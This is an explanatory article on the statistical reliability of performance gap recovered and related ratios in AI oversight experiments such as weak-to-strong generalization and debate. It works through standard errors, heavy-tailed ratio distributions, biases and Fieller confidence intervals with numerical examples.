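# Statistical reliability of performance gap recovered and similar ratios in AI oversight experiments

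## What does "performance gap recovered" measure, and which experiments report it?

Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a score that researchers report in experiments on overseeing AI systems. It is the fraction of the possible improvement that a technique achieves. For example, if a technique raises test accuracy from 60% to 70%, and perfect supervision would have raised it to 80%, the technique has recovered half of the gap and its PGR is 0.5. The three measured accuracies used to calculate PGR each contain random error, because a test has a limited number of questions and a training run depends partly on chance, so the PGR contains random error too.

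The measure is used in research on scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems on tasks where they outperform their supervisors. Developers train chatbots largely on human ratings of their answers, which works as long as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI paper by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of intricate code. No rater could reliably tell whether such code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run.

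Testing a remedy directly is hard because when a model really does surpass its supervisors, nobody has the correct answers to grade it against. Burns and colleagues instead proposed an analogy that uses tasks with known answers. A small language model stands in for the human supervisor, and a much larger one stands in for the system that needs supervising. The researchers have the correct answers throughout and can choose which model trains on them.

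### The three arms and the formula

The experiment has three conditions, or arms, as in a clinical trial.

In the weak arm, the researchers fine-tune a small model on correct answers, meaning they train an existing model further on examples of the task. Its test accuracy is the weak score, W. This small model then labels a new batch of examples, making some mistakes. In the student arm, the researchers fine-tune a large model only on those labels, and its accuracy is the student score, S. In the ceiling arm, they fine-tune the same large model on correct answers, and its accuracy is the ceiling score, C. Burns and colleagues loosely describe the ceiling as everything the strong model knows about the task.

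The student score means little without the other two. A student that learned its lesson perfectly would reproduce the supervisor's labels, errors and all, and S would equal W. But a large model has already picked up a good deal about most tasks from its earlier training on text, and flawed labels may be enough to show it which task to do. It can then get questions right that its supervisor got wrong. W shows what the supervisor could manage alone, C shows what the large model could manage with a flawless supervisor, and the interest lies in where S falls between them:

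$$\text{PGR} = \frac{S - W}{C - W}$$

The denominator, C − W, is the gap, G. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on the correct answers.

A small side experiment in the same paper used AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, as the supervisor on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. A student built on a more modern vision model reached 60.7% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 63.7% when trained on the correct ones. The student gained 4.1 points out of a possible 7.1, a PGR of about 58%.

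Burns and colleagues repeated this with a stronger vision model. That student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, so it recovered 7.6 of 18.3 points, or about 42%. It was more accurate than the first student but had a lower PGR because its ceiling was higher. PGR measures how well the supervision brings out the student's ability, rather than how good the resulting model is.

### The 2023 experiments

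The main experiments in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* used pretrained language models from the GPT-4 family, which share an architecture and training data. Their training compute varied by a factor of about ten million, so the researchers could pair supervisors and students of very different sizes. They did this in three settings.

The largest setting was a set of 22 public language datasets, on subjects that included ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned every dataset into yes-or-no questions and balanced the answers so that guessing scores 50%. In the chess setting, the task was to find the best first move in a puzzle. The researchers used 50,000 puzzles to train the supervisor, another 50,000 to train the student and 5,000 for the test. The last setting was reward modelling, a step in training chatbots in which a model learns to predict which of two responses a human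 rater would prefer. The researchers used OpenAI's own ChatGPT data for this setting.

With plain fine-tuning on the weak labels, students beat their supervisors in almost every setting, but by varying amounts. On the language datasets, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a 2019 model. Far weaker supervisors still gave a PGR above 20%. In chess, PGR was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor was close to its student in size. Results were weakest in reward modelling, where PGR was usually roughly 10% and almost never passed 20%, even for closely matched pairs.

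Later researchers were drawn to a result on the language datasets, where Burns and colleagues improved PGR by changing the student's training target. Their "confidence loss" trains the student towards a mixture of the weak label and the student's own current answer, with that answer converted to a firm yes or no. The weight on the student's own answer grew over the first fifth of training, to as much as 0.75 for the largest students. The method is meant to let a student with good prior knowledge keep its own answer when its supervisor is wrong. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR over the 22 datasets rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, the method did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning.

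Burns and colleagues used other methods for chess and reward modelling. For chess, they passed the labels up through a chain of models of increasing size instead of directly from the weakest to the strongest. For reward modelling, they first trained the student to produce the chatbot conversations in the data, without showing it which response the raters had preferred. This also helps a model trained on correct labels, so it raises the ceiling as well as the student's performance. They therefore gave the ceiling model the same extra training before computing PGR, and still found that PGR improved by about 10 to 20 percentage points. Any PGR needs a ceiling measured with the method under test, or it mixes the effect of better supervision with the effect of a better model.

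All of these figures describe models from 2023, and they now serve as the reference point for later work.

### Why divide at all?

Performance gap recovered divides the student's gain in points, S − W, by the gap between the supervisor's level and the ceiling, because the same gain means different things on different tasks. Four points may be the whole gap on a task where the small model is already nearly as good as the large one, but they are a poor result where the two models are thirty points apart. Dividing by the gap puts every task on one scale. Without that scale, we could learn little about supervision from a median over 22 datasets. We also need it to compare chess with reward modelling, or to test whether a technique still works as the student grows and the ceiling rises with it.

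The ratio has a further convenience. Shifting all three scores by a constant leaves it unchanged, because the constant cancels in each difference, and so does multiplying them all by a constant, which cancels between top and bottom:

$$\frac{(aS+b)-(aW+b)}{(aC+b)-(aW+b)} = \frac{S-W}{C-W}$$

PGR is therefore the same whether researchers report accuracies or error rates, and whether or not they first correct the scores for lucky guesses, which are more common on a yes-or-no test than on one with four options. A nonlinear transformation can change PGR, such as converting accuracy to log-odds, a common alternative that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In the ImageNet example, using log-odds would lower the PGR from 42% to 38%.

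### The same fraction elsewhere

Later work on weak supervision adopted the measure largely unchanged. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the same training steps and formula, and *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) applies them to image classifiers whose test images differ from their training images. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), AI agents tried to raise PGR.

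Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, changed the kind of weakness. Their supervisor makes no mistakes but can only label easy questions. A model learns from, say, high-school science problems and then takes a test of college problems. They call their measure supervision gap recovered:

$$\text{SGR} = \frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}}$$

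All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions, measured after training on easy data, after no training on the task, and after training on hard data. The experiments used open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and four question-answering datasets, and in most of them the ratio was between 70% and 100%. It fell when the training questions were very easy. On college-level science and mathematics questions, the ratio was 74% after training on eighth-grade examples and 57% after training on third-grade examples.

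SGR measures improvement from the unsupervised strong model's score, whereas PGR measures it from the weak supervisor's score. Hase and colleagues chose the strong model as their baseline because, in their experiments, a strong model with no task training could do far better than a weak model with plenty. In a hypothetical case, the weak supervisor scores 40%, the untrained strong model 60%, the student 68% and the ceiling 70%. The student has then recovered 93% of the gap measured from the supervisor, but 80% measured from the untrained strong model. In the 2023 chess experiments, some students with very weak supervisors scored below the same model with no fine-tuning. Training on the weak labels had reduced their accuracy, but PGR doesn't show this loss because it starts from the supervisor's score.

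Performance gap recovered also seems well suited to studies of debate. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do picks one. Here the weak party makes the final decision with help from strong models, so the middle score is the judge's accuracy after hearing the debate. The lowest score is the accuracy of a judge with no help, and the highest is the accuracy of a judge with full information.

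Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) compute performance gap recovered in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Their questions concern short stories that the debaters can read and the judge cannot. The "naive" judge sees only the question and two possible answers, while the "expert" judge also gets the full story. With language models as judges, debate recovered about 60% of the gap between naive and expert accuracy on a set of 400 questions. The main text reports accuracies of 48% for the naive judge, 76% after a debate and 92.5% for the expert, which give a similar ratio of about 63%. Human judges went from 60% unaided to 88% with debate, but there is no comparable ratio for them because the study had no human expert condition. Khan and colleagues cite 89% accuracy from earlier annotators who had read the stories, which they regard as a lower bound.

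Most related studies report accuracies or differences in percentage points rather than a ratio. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks and gives its main results as judge accuracy. A ratio would have been hard to calculate for six of those tasks with the conditions tested, because the expert condition gives the judge an article that the debaters have read, and only three tasks come with an article. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) estimates an upper bound of 92.5% and reports that judges reached 84% with human debate, 8.5 points below it. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026), which studies reward models trained with weak labels, also reports differences in points. When the test data came from a different source than the training data, scores were lower with weak labels than with correct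 labels from the same source, by 1.15 points with plain fine-tuning and 0.23 points with a method called ANCHOR.

*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), a study with human participants, uses a fraction that resembles PGR but measures something different. The study tested an AI assistant for court staff who check requests for a default judgment, the ruling a court can make when a defendant never responds. The fraction is the human-AI team's gain over the unaided human, divided by the absolute difference between the AI alone and the human alone. The formula doesn't include expert performance. When the AI is more accurate than the human, a value of 1 means that the team matched the AI alone, but the team could still be far from correct.

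### Accuracy, standard errors, seeds and splits

Every term in these fractions is an estimate. When a model answers 80% of a test correctly, the figure describes those particular questions. What a researcher wants to know is the share it would get right among all questions of that type, and another test of the same length would have given a somewhat different answer. The standard error is the typical size of this random error. For an accuracy it follows from a short argument. Score each answer 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the true accuracy is p, a single score has variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent questions divides the variance by n, and the square root brings it back to the scale of the accuracy itself:

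$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Kenton and colleagues sampled 128 questions for each task. If a judge is right 80% of the time, its measured accuracy with one protocol on one task has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. With 5,000 questions, the number of chess puzzles in the test set of Burns and colleagues, the standard error would be 0.6 points. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many.

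A confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. The usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, so the interval for the judge's 80% accuracy on 128 questions is 73% to 87%. The 95% means that if many researchers repeated the experiment and each computed an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

The formula treats the model as fixed and accounts only for chance in which questions were chosen for the test. Training also involves chance, because the training program uses random numbers, for instance to shuffle the examples. A starting number called the random seed determines the whole sequence of random numbers. Changing only the seed produces a slightly different model with a slightly different accuracy.

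Chance also affects the data split, the division of a dataset into portions for training and testing. A weak-to-strong experiment needs more portions than most experiments. On the language datasets, Burns and colleagues trained the supervisor on half of the training data, had it label the other half for the student, and tested all three arms on separate questions. They kept related items together, so two questions about the same passage were never in different halves. A different split would have produced a different supervisor, different weak labels and a different student.

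In practice, the two sources of chance often vary together. Hase and colleagues averaged their results over five random seeds, but each seed also determined which examples were used for training and which were left for testing. Test questions were also scarce. One of their datasets had only 603 hard questions, and they limited most training sets to 160 examples to leave enough for testing.

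## What happens to the figure when the gap is small?

When the gap is small, modest errors in the three measured scores can change PGR substantially. If the student's measured accuracy is one percentage point too high, PGR rises by 0.02 when the gap is 50 points, but by 0.5 when the gap is 2 points. An error of 0.5 would make a student that recovered half of the gap appear to match the ceiling.

### How an error in each arm moves PGR

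Write R for PGR, so that R = (S − W)/G. To find the effect of a small error in one score, hold the other two fixed and differentiate:

$$\frac{\partial R}{\partial S} = \frac{1}{G}, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial C} = -\frac{S-W}{G^2} = -\frac{R}{G}, \qquad \frac{\partial R}{\partial W} = -\frac{C-S}{G^2} = -\frac{1-R}{G}$$

The last step uses the fact that C − S, the part of the gap the student failed to recover, equals (1 − R)G.

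An error in the student's score always counts in full. Errors in the ceiling and the weak score are weighted by R and 1 − R respectively, so a ceiling error has little effect when the student barely beats its supervisor, and a weak-score error has little effect when the student is near the ceiling. The three rates add up to zero because shifting all three scores equally leaves PGR unchanged.

If the errors in the three arms are independent, their variances add once each is multiplied by the square of its rate:

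$$\text{var}(\hat R) \approx \frac{\text{var}(S) + R^2\,\text{var}(C) + (1-R)^2\,\text{var}(W)}{G^2}$$

The hat marks the measured value, and the square root of this variance is the standard error of PGR. This approach, called the delta method, treats the ratio as linear near its estimate, which is accurate only when the errors are small compared with the gap. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. In practice, models that answer the same test questions tend to have errors in the same direction, which usually reduces the standard error of PGR, while randomness in training increases it.

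### A wide gap and a narrow one

In two hypothetical experiments, each arm answers 1,000 test questions with independent errors, and the student recovers exactly half of the gap.

| | Wide gap | Narrow gap |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, student and ceiling scores | 0.70, 0.75, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.71, 0.72 |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gap | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Standard error of the gap | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| Standard error of PGR | 0.17 | 0.88 |

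The score variances come from the formula p(1 − p)/n. For the wide gap, the variance of PGR is

$$\frac{0.0001875 + 0.25 \times 0.00016 + 0.25 \times 0.00021}{0.10^2} = 0.028$$

and its square root is 0.17. For the narrow gap it is

$$\frac{0.0002059 + 0.25 \times 0.0002016 + 0.25 \times 0.00021}{0.02^2} = 0.772$$

with a square root of 0.88. The top lines are nearly the same. Almost all of the difference comes from dividing by a gap that is five times smaller.

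About two-thirds of the variance in both cases comes from the student arm, so extra test questions help most there. But to bring the standard error in the narrow case down to 0.17, the researchers would need about 27,600 questions per arm instead of 1,000. A small test makes the figure unreliable even when the gap is wide. With 128 questions, the number Kenton and colleagues sampled for each debate task, the wide-gap experiment would have a standard error of 0.47.

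A useful summary is the gap z-score, the estimated gap divided by its standard error. It is 5.2 in the wide case and 0.99 in the narrow one, where the estimated gap is about as large as its standard error.

### Why 0.88 is still too optimistic

With a standard error of 0.88, the 95% range for the measured PGR would be roughly −1.2 to 2.2. That would make the figure nearly useless, and the true range is much wider because the straight-line approximation is no longer accurate. In the narrow case, measuring the ceiling one point too low gives a PGR of 0.01/0.01, or 1.0, compared with 0.75 under the approximation. If the ceiling is measured two points too low, the denominator is zero and PGR is undefined.

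An accuracy is an average over many questions, so its error approximately follows a normal distribution (the bell curve). PGR is then one normal variable divided by another. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for researchers in psychology and neuroscience, explains that such ratios cause problems because y/x grows without bound as x approaches 0. If the denominator follows a normal distribution, the ratio has neither a mean nor a variance.

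The average size of PGR is infinite, by the following rough argument. The chance that the measured gap lands within a small distance of zero is proportional to that distance, so landing within 0.0001 is a tenth as likely as landing within 0.001. But the resulting values of PGR are about ten times as large. Each tenfold step towards zero therefore adds about the same amount to the average, and there are infinitely many steps.

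The limiting case is the Cauchy distribution, which describes the ratio of two normal variables whose true means are both zero. It is bell-shaped, but its tails are much heavier than a normal distribution's. As Franz notes, the average of many independent Cauchy values follows the same distribution as a single value, so averaging them does not reduce the spread.

Few experiments have a true gap of exactly zero, but the ratio has heavy tails whatever the true gap is. Cedilnik, Košmelj and Blejec (2004), in *The Distribution of the Ratio of Jointly Normal Variables*, derive the density of the ratio for any means, variances and correlation. It is a Cauchy density multiplied by a factor that approaches the same positive constant in both tails, so the tails always fall off as slowly as Cauchy tails. The result applies to PGR because it allows the numerator and denominator to be correlated, which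 they are whenever both contain W.

Their formula also gives the centre of the Cauchy part. For PGR with independent arms, it is

$$\frac{\text{var}(W)}{\text{var}(W) + \text{var}(C)}$$

which is about one half when the two scores have similar standard errors. This has an awkward consequence. Suppose all three models are equally accurate, so there is no gap to recover, and their scores differ only by chance. The measured PGR then has a median of 0.5, and values near 0.5 are the most likely. A quarter of results fall below −0.37 and a quarter above 1.37. A paper that reports recovering "about half of the gap" on a task with hardly any gap may be reporting noise.

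How much do the tails matter when the gap is small but real? Marsaglia (2006), in *Ratios of Normal Variables*, provides a way to work it out. Marsaglia had met the problem in the early 1960s in a medical application, where estimates of the life span of red blood cells turned out to be ratios of normal variables. He shows that any such ratio can be shifted and rescaled into the form

$$\frac{a + x}{b + y}$$

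where x and y are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. For PGR, b is the true gap divided by its standard error, and a grows with the distance between the true PGR and the centre of the Cauchy part. The density is then a mixture of a Cauchy distribution and another distribution, and the Cauchy share is

$$p = e^{-\frac{1}{2}(a^2+b^2)}$$

The Cauchy share is about one in a million in the wide-gap example, where a is 0.41 and b is 5.2, and 62% in the narrow-gap example, where a is 0.01 and b is 0.99.

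In the narrow-gap case, half of all measured values would fall between about −0.1 and 1.1, much as a normal curve with a standard error of 0.88 predicts. But the central 95% would run from about −6.3 to 7.3, whereas the normal curve predicts −1.2 to 2.2. About one repetition in thirty would give a PGR more than 10 away from the true value, which would practically never happen under the normal curve.

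Real test scores behave a little less erratically than this theory predicts. Accuracy on 1,000 questions moves in steps of 0.001, so a nonzero measured gap must be at least that large. The measured gap is exactly zero in about 1.2% of repetitions of the narrow-gap experiment.

### When is a normal approximation good enough?

In theory, the PGR in the wide-gap example has no mean or variance either, but this makes no practical difference because the measured gap would be negative only about once in ten million repetitions. Marsaglia assumes that the denominator never falls more than four standard deviations below its mean. The ratio then has a mean and a variance, and he gives simple formulas for both. For the wide-gap example, they give a mean PGR of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.18, close to the 0.17 from the delta method.

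Several statisticians have proposed conditions under which such approximations hold, mostly as limits on the denominator's coefficient of variation (its standard deviation divided by its mean). If calculated with the true gap, this is the reciprocal of the gap z-score. *A Note on the Ratio of Two Normally Distributed Variables* gives a limit of 0.39, but for a transformed version of the ratio, not the ratio itself. Franz recommends the delta method for 95% intervals only when the coefficient is below one third, a limit he checked by simulation. Marsaglia requires b above 4 and a below 2.256.

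Díaz-Francés and Rubio (2013), in *On the existence of a normal approximation to the distribution*, note that earlier conditions for treating a ratio as approximately normal rested on simulations and empirical results. They prove that a normal approximation exists on an interval around the true ratio if the coefficients of variation meet certain conditions. *The distribution of the ratio of two independent normals*, a worked guide to their result, gives the main condition: the denominator's coefficient of variation must be below 0.1. The proof assumes that the numerator and denominator are independent, so it does not directly cover PGR.

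The table gives each limit as a gap z-score, along with the smallest gap that would meet it with a weak score of 0.70 and 1,000 questions per arm.

| Source | Gap z-score above | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| *A Note on the Ratio of Two Normally Distributed Variables* | 2.6 | 5 points |
| Franz | 3 | 6 points |
| Marsaglia | 4 | 8 points |
| Díaz-Francés and Rubio | 10 | 18 points |

The limits differ partly because Franz asks whether an interval contains the true ratio as often as it should, while Díaz-Francés and Rubio want a guarantee about the shape of the curve. For someone reading a paper on AI oversight, a gap z-score of 3 or 4 seems a reasonable minimum. The wide-gap example meets every limit except the strictest, and the narrow-gap example meets none. However, experimenters do not know the true gap, and a measured z-score just above 3 may be partly due to luck. The Fieller interval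 needs no cut-off because it allows the range of plausible ratios to be unbounded.

### Negative gaps and biased ratios

In the narrow-gap example, the measured ceiling falls below the measured weak score in about 16% of repetitions. PGR's denominator is then negative, so a better student gets a lower PGR. Suppose the measured scores are 0.71 for the weak supervisor, 0.73 for the student and 0.70 for the ceiling. The student beat both other models, but its PGR is 0.02/(−0.01), or −2.

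The opposite mistake is harder to notice from the ratio alone. If the supervisor scores 0.72, the student 0.71 and the ceiling 0.70, both differences in the ratio are negative, so their signs cancel and PGR is 0.5. This happens to be the correct value for the example, although the measured order of the models is reversed.

The measured ratio is also biased, meaning that it misses the true value systematically as well as at random. As Franz explains, one can see this by carrying the approximation to second order, with terms for the curvature of the ratio. For PGR with independent arms, the result is

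$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{R\,\text{var}(C) - (1-R)\,\text{var}(W)}{G^2}$$

In an experiment like the wide-gap one, with supervisor and ceiling fixed, the bias is at most about 0.02 in either direction for a true PGR between 0 and 1. This is negligible compared with a standard error of 0.17. Statisticians have proposed several corrections, but Franz reports that in practice they do little better than the plain ratio.

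When the gap is small, the measured PGR has no mean to compare with the true value, so bias in this sense is not meaningful. The median still exists, but it drifts towards the centre of the Cauchy part. If a supervisor and a student both have a true accuracy of 0.70 and the ceiling is 0.72, the true PGR is zero, but the median measured PGR with 1,000 questions per arm is about 0.2. Small gaps therefore make useless methods look better than they are and excellent ones look worse, because the median for excellent methods drifts down towards 0.5. Repeating the experiment and taking the median of the ratios would not remove this error.

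### The weak score appears twice

An error in W, the supervisor's measured accuracy, changes both the student's gain and the gap. If the supervisor scores higher on the test by chance, the measured PGR falls even though the supervision hasn't changed.

Several supervisors might all have a true accuracy of 0.70, with students at 0.75 and a ceiling of 0.80, as in the wide-gap example. If one supervisor scores 0.715, about one standard error too high, and another scores 0.685, their PGRs are 0.41 and 0.57 when the student and ceiling scores are measured correctly. On a chart of PGR against supervisor accuracy, the lower-scoring supervisor would seem to bring out more of its student's ability. With errors in all the arms, the correlation between measured W and measured PGR would be about −0.43. The correlation would be stronger for less successful methods. At a true PGR of 0.1, typical of reward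 modelling in the 2023 experiments, it would be about −0.67 if the three arms had equal standard errors.

The statistician Karl Pearson described this kind of effect in an 1897 paper on measurements of organs and called it spurious correlation. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* illustrates it with three bones of the human skeleton. If someone puts measurements of the bones into groups of three at random, the measurements in each group are unrelated. But if they then divide two of the measurements in each group by the third, the two ratios will have a correlation of probably about 0.5, because they share a denominator.

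Measured PGR is also correlated with the measured gap. Here the direction depends on the true PGR, because errors in W and C pull in opposite directions:

$$\text{cov}(\hat R, \hat G) \approx \frac{(1-R)\,\text{var}(W) - R\,\text{var}(C)}{G}$$

With equal standard errors in the three arms, the correlation between the errors in the measured PGR and the measured gap is 0.5 when the true PGR is 0, roughly zero when it is 0.5, and −0.5 when it is 1. Noise alone can therefore make a poor method seem to work better on tasks with large measured gaps, and a good method on tasks with small ones.

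These correlations describe repeated measurements of the same true values. In a real comparison, the supervisors also differ in true accuracy, and the more they differ, the less the noise matters. If their accuracies range from 55% to 85%, a standard error of 1.4 points will not create much of a trend.

A ratio can mislead even when both of its parts are measured perfectly. Franz warns that it is a fair summary only if the numerator is proportional to the denominator. He uses an example from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who imagined a researcher comparing the numbers of storks and babies in different counties. Larger counties have more of both, so the researcher divides each by the number of women. The birth rate and the stork rate are still strongly correlated, because births in the data follow a straight line that does not pass through zero, so dividing by the number of women does not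 remove the effect of county size.

The same can happen with PGR. Suppose students always gain one point plus 30% of the gap, whoever supervises them. With a gap of 10 points, the gain is 4 points and PGR is 0.4. With a gap of 2 points, the gain is 1.6 points and PGR is 0.8. PGR doubles as the supervisor approaches the ceiling, even though the rule linking gain to gap is the same. If a student instead has a fixed score below the ceiling, whoever supervises it, PGR falls as the gap shrinks. For example, a student that always scores 0.75 under a ceiling of 0.80 has a PGR of 0.75 when its supervisor scores 0.60, but only 0.17 when its supervisor scores 0.74.

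Whether such a trend is misleading depends on the claim. *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* notes that correlations between ratios are not necessarily deceptive, depending on whether the causes under study act on the ratios or on the absolute quantities. PGR is the natural scale if supervision passes on a certain fraction of the missing ability, but if supervision adds a roughly fixed number of points, a trend in PGR mostly reflects the size of the gap.

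A claim that PGR falls as supervisors get stronger therefore needs particular care, since noise in the weak score produces the same pattern. Two safeguards help with this noise, though not with the stork problem. One is to measure supervisor strength on separate test questions from those used for PGR. The other is to plot PGR against the supervisor's size or training compute, which luck on the test cannot affect.

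Noise in the weak score, W, is less of a problem for claims that PGR rises with supervisor strength. In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, PGR rose as the supervisors came closer to the student in size. Errors in W would have pushed the trend the other way, so they cannot explain it. But the gap also narrows as supervisors get stronger, so the highest PGR values may be the least certain, and a fixed gain in points could account for some of the rise.

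Controlling for the gap can change a result considerably. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines whether students improve more when they make different mistakes from their supervisors. The correlation between the models' similarity and the improvement from weak-to-strong training was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. Much of the correlation's strength had therefore come from the accuracy gap. Even this adjustment may be incomplete, because the standard method assumes that the control variable has negligible error, and a measured gap contains the errors of two scores.

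## How is a confidence interval for the ratio computed?

Researchers can compute a confidence interval for PGR with the delta method, Fieller's method, a bootstrap or a Bayesian simulation. These methods give nearly the same interval when the gap is several times its standard error. If the gap is small relative to its standard error, one method may give a modest range while another gives an interval that includes every value.

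Every method takes the three scores and the size of their random errors as inputs. In the examples below, the only random error comes from which questions were on the test. Including variation between training runs would change the inputs but not the methods.

### The delta method

The delta method puts the standard error from the previous section on either side of the measured PGR. It helps to give the top line of that formula a name. For any value r, and with independent errors in the three arms, let

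$$V(r) = \text{var}(S) + r^2\,\text{var}(C) + (1-r)^2\,\text{var}(W)$$

The 95% interval is then

$$\hat R \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{V(\hat R)}}{|G|}$$

In the wide-gap example (scores of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80 on 1,000 questions per arm), this gives 0.5 ± 0.33, or 0.17 to 0.83. In the narrow-gap example (0.70, 0.71 and 0.72), it gives the same interval found earlier, −1.2 to 2.2.

The method requires approximately normal scores and a straight-line approximation that fails as the gap shrinks. It also always produces a symmetric, finite interval, so a reader who sees −1.2 to 2.2 may wrongly conclude that the experiment has ruled out a PGR of 5.

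When the gap is large, the choice of method makes little difference. The debate experiments of Khan and colleagues had a PGR of about 0.63 and a gap of 44.5 points. If each accuracy came from 400 independent questions, the gap would be nearly 16 standard errors wide, and the delta method and Fieller's method would give the same interval to two decimal places, 0.52 to 0.74.

### Fieller's method

The statistician Edgar Fieller published his method in 1940, in a paper on standardising insulin. The method avoids dividing by the gap. For each possible value r of the ratio, it tests whether the three scores are compatible with r.

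Write D for the student's gain, S − W. If the true PGR is r, the true gain is r times the true gap, so the quantity

$$D - rG = (S-W) - r(C-W) = S - rC - (1-r)W$$

has a true value of zero. It is a sum of scores with fixed weights, so if the scores are normal, it is exactly normal too, however small the gap is. Its variance is V(r). A standard test rejects r if the measured D − rG is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The Fieller interval consists of every r that survives:

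$$(D - rG)^2 \le 1.96^2\, V(r)$$

The delta method turns out to be a near relative. Since D − rG equals (R̂ − r)G, the delta interval consists of every r with

$$(D - rG)^2 \le 1.96^2\, V(\hat R)$$

The two methods differ only on the right-hand side, where the delta method uses the variance at the measured PGR for every candidate and Fieller's method computes a separate variance for each. Because r multiplies the error in the gap, V(r) grows with r² for candidates far from zero. Fieller's method can therefore keep a distant candidate even when D − rG is large.

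The weak score needs care here because W appears in both the gain and the gap. Written in terms of these two differences, the variance is

$$V(r) = \text{var}(D) - 2r\,\text{cov}(D,G) + r^2\,\text{var}(G), \qquad \text{cov}(D,G) = \text{var}(W)$$

If a researcher takes the standard errors of the gain and the gap from a paper and treats the two estimates as independent, the middle term drops out of the formula. In the wide-gap example, Fieller's method would then give an interval of 0.11 to 1.06 instead of 0.13 to 0.84, and the interval would no longer exclude full recovery. If the arms answer the same test questions, their scores have further covariances, and these go into the same formula.

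To find the limits, collect the powers of r:

$$k_2 r^2 - 2k_1 r + k_0 \le 0$$

$$k_2 = G^2 - 1.96^2\,\text{var}(G), \quad k_1 = DG - 1.96^2\,\text{cov}(D,G), \quad k_0 = D^2 - 1.96^2\,\text{var}(D)$$

The limits are the two roots,

$$r = \frac{k_1 \pm \sqrt{k_1^2 - k_2 k_0}}{k_2}$$

For the wide gap, the gain D is 0.05 with variance 0.0003975, the gap G is 0.10 with variance 0.00037, and their covariance is 0.00021. These values give k₂ = 0.00858, k₁ = 0.00419 and k₀ = 0.00097. The roots are 0.13 and 0.84, which are the ends of the interval. This interval is close to the delta method's but is not symmetric about the estimate of 0.5.

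For the narrow gap, k₂ = −0.00118, k₁ = −0.00061 and k₀ = −0.00150. The expression under the square root is negative, so there are no real roots. The inequality therefore holds for every r, and the Fieller interval is the whole number line.

With very few measurements, statisticians replace 1.96 with a larger multiplier from Student's t-distribution. Franz gives an example with three pairs of measurements from nerve cells in the retina, where the multiplier is 4.30. The mean of the denominator was 4.34 standard errors from zero, so it was barely significantly different from zero. The measured ratio was 1.88. The delta method gave an interval of −1.88 to 5.64, and Fieller's method gave −0.02 to 498.75.

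### The three shapes

A 95% Fieller interval is bounded exactly when k₂ is positive, which happens when G² is more than 1.96² times the variance of G. This is equivalent to the gap's z-score being above 1.96 in absolute value, so the interval is bounded exactly when the measured gap differs significantly from zero at the 5% level.

When k₂ is negative, the parabola opens downwards. If it has roots, the confidence set contains every value outside them. If it has no roots, the set contains every value. The set is never empty, because it always includes the measured PGR, which makes D − rG zero.

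A confidence set can have a hole in the middle when the gap could be either positive or negative. Suppose the supervisor scores 0.70, the ceiling 0.72 and the student 0.76. The gain of 6 points is three standard errors from zero, so the student is almost certainly better than its supervisor. The gap of 2 points could easily be slightly positive or slightly negative. PGR is a large positive number if the gap is slightly positive, and a large negative number if it is slightly negative. Fieller's method therefore excludes the values between −1.7 and 1.04 and keeps everything else.

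von Luxburg and Franz (2007), in *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios*, show how to read all three shapes off a picture. Plot the measured gap on the horizontal axis and the measured gain on the vertical axis. PGR is the slope of the line from the origin to this point. Now draw an ellipse around the point to represent the random error in both differences, tilted to reflect their covariance. The Fieller interval contains the slope of every line through the origin that touches the ellipse.

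If the ellipse lies entirely to one side of the vertical axis, these lines form a wedge with a largest and a smallest slope, and the interval is bounded. If the ellipse crosses the vertical axis, some of the lines are nearly vertical, so their slopes have no upper or lower limit. If the ellipse contains the origin, every line through the origin touches it. The gain and the gap may then both be zero, so no value of the ratio can be ruled out.

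Fieller's interval is the whole line exactly when the Cauchy share of the ratio's distribution, computed from the measured scores with Marsaglia's formula, is above about 15%. In the narrow-gap example, that share is 62%.

The change from a useful interval to an unbounded one is gradual. The table shows both methods for a supervisor at 0.70 with 1,000 questions per arm and a student that recovers half of the measured gap.

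| Gap | Gap z-score | Delta method | Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5.2 | 0.17 to 0.83 | 0.13 to 0.84 |
| 6 points | 3.0 | −0.06 to 1.06 | −0.26 to 1.21 |
| 4 points | 2.0 | −0.35 to 1.35 | −4.8 to 4.5 |
| 2 points | 1.0 | −1.2 to 2.2 | all values |

At 4 points, the Fieller interval is barely bounded and more than five times as wide as the delta interval.

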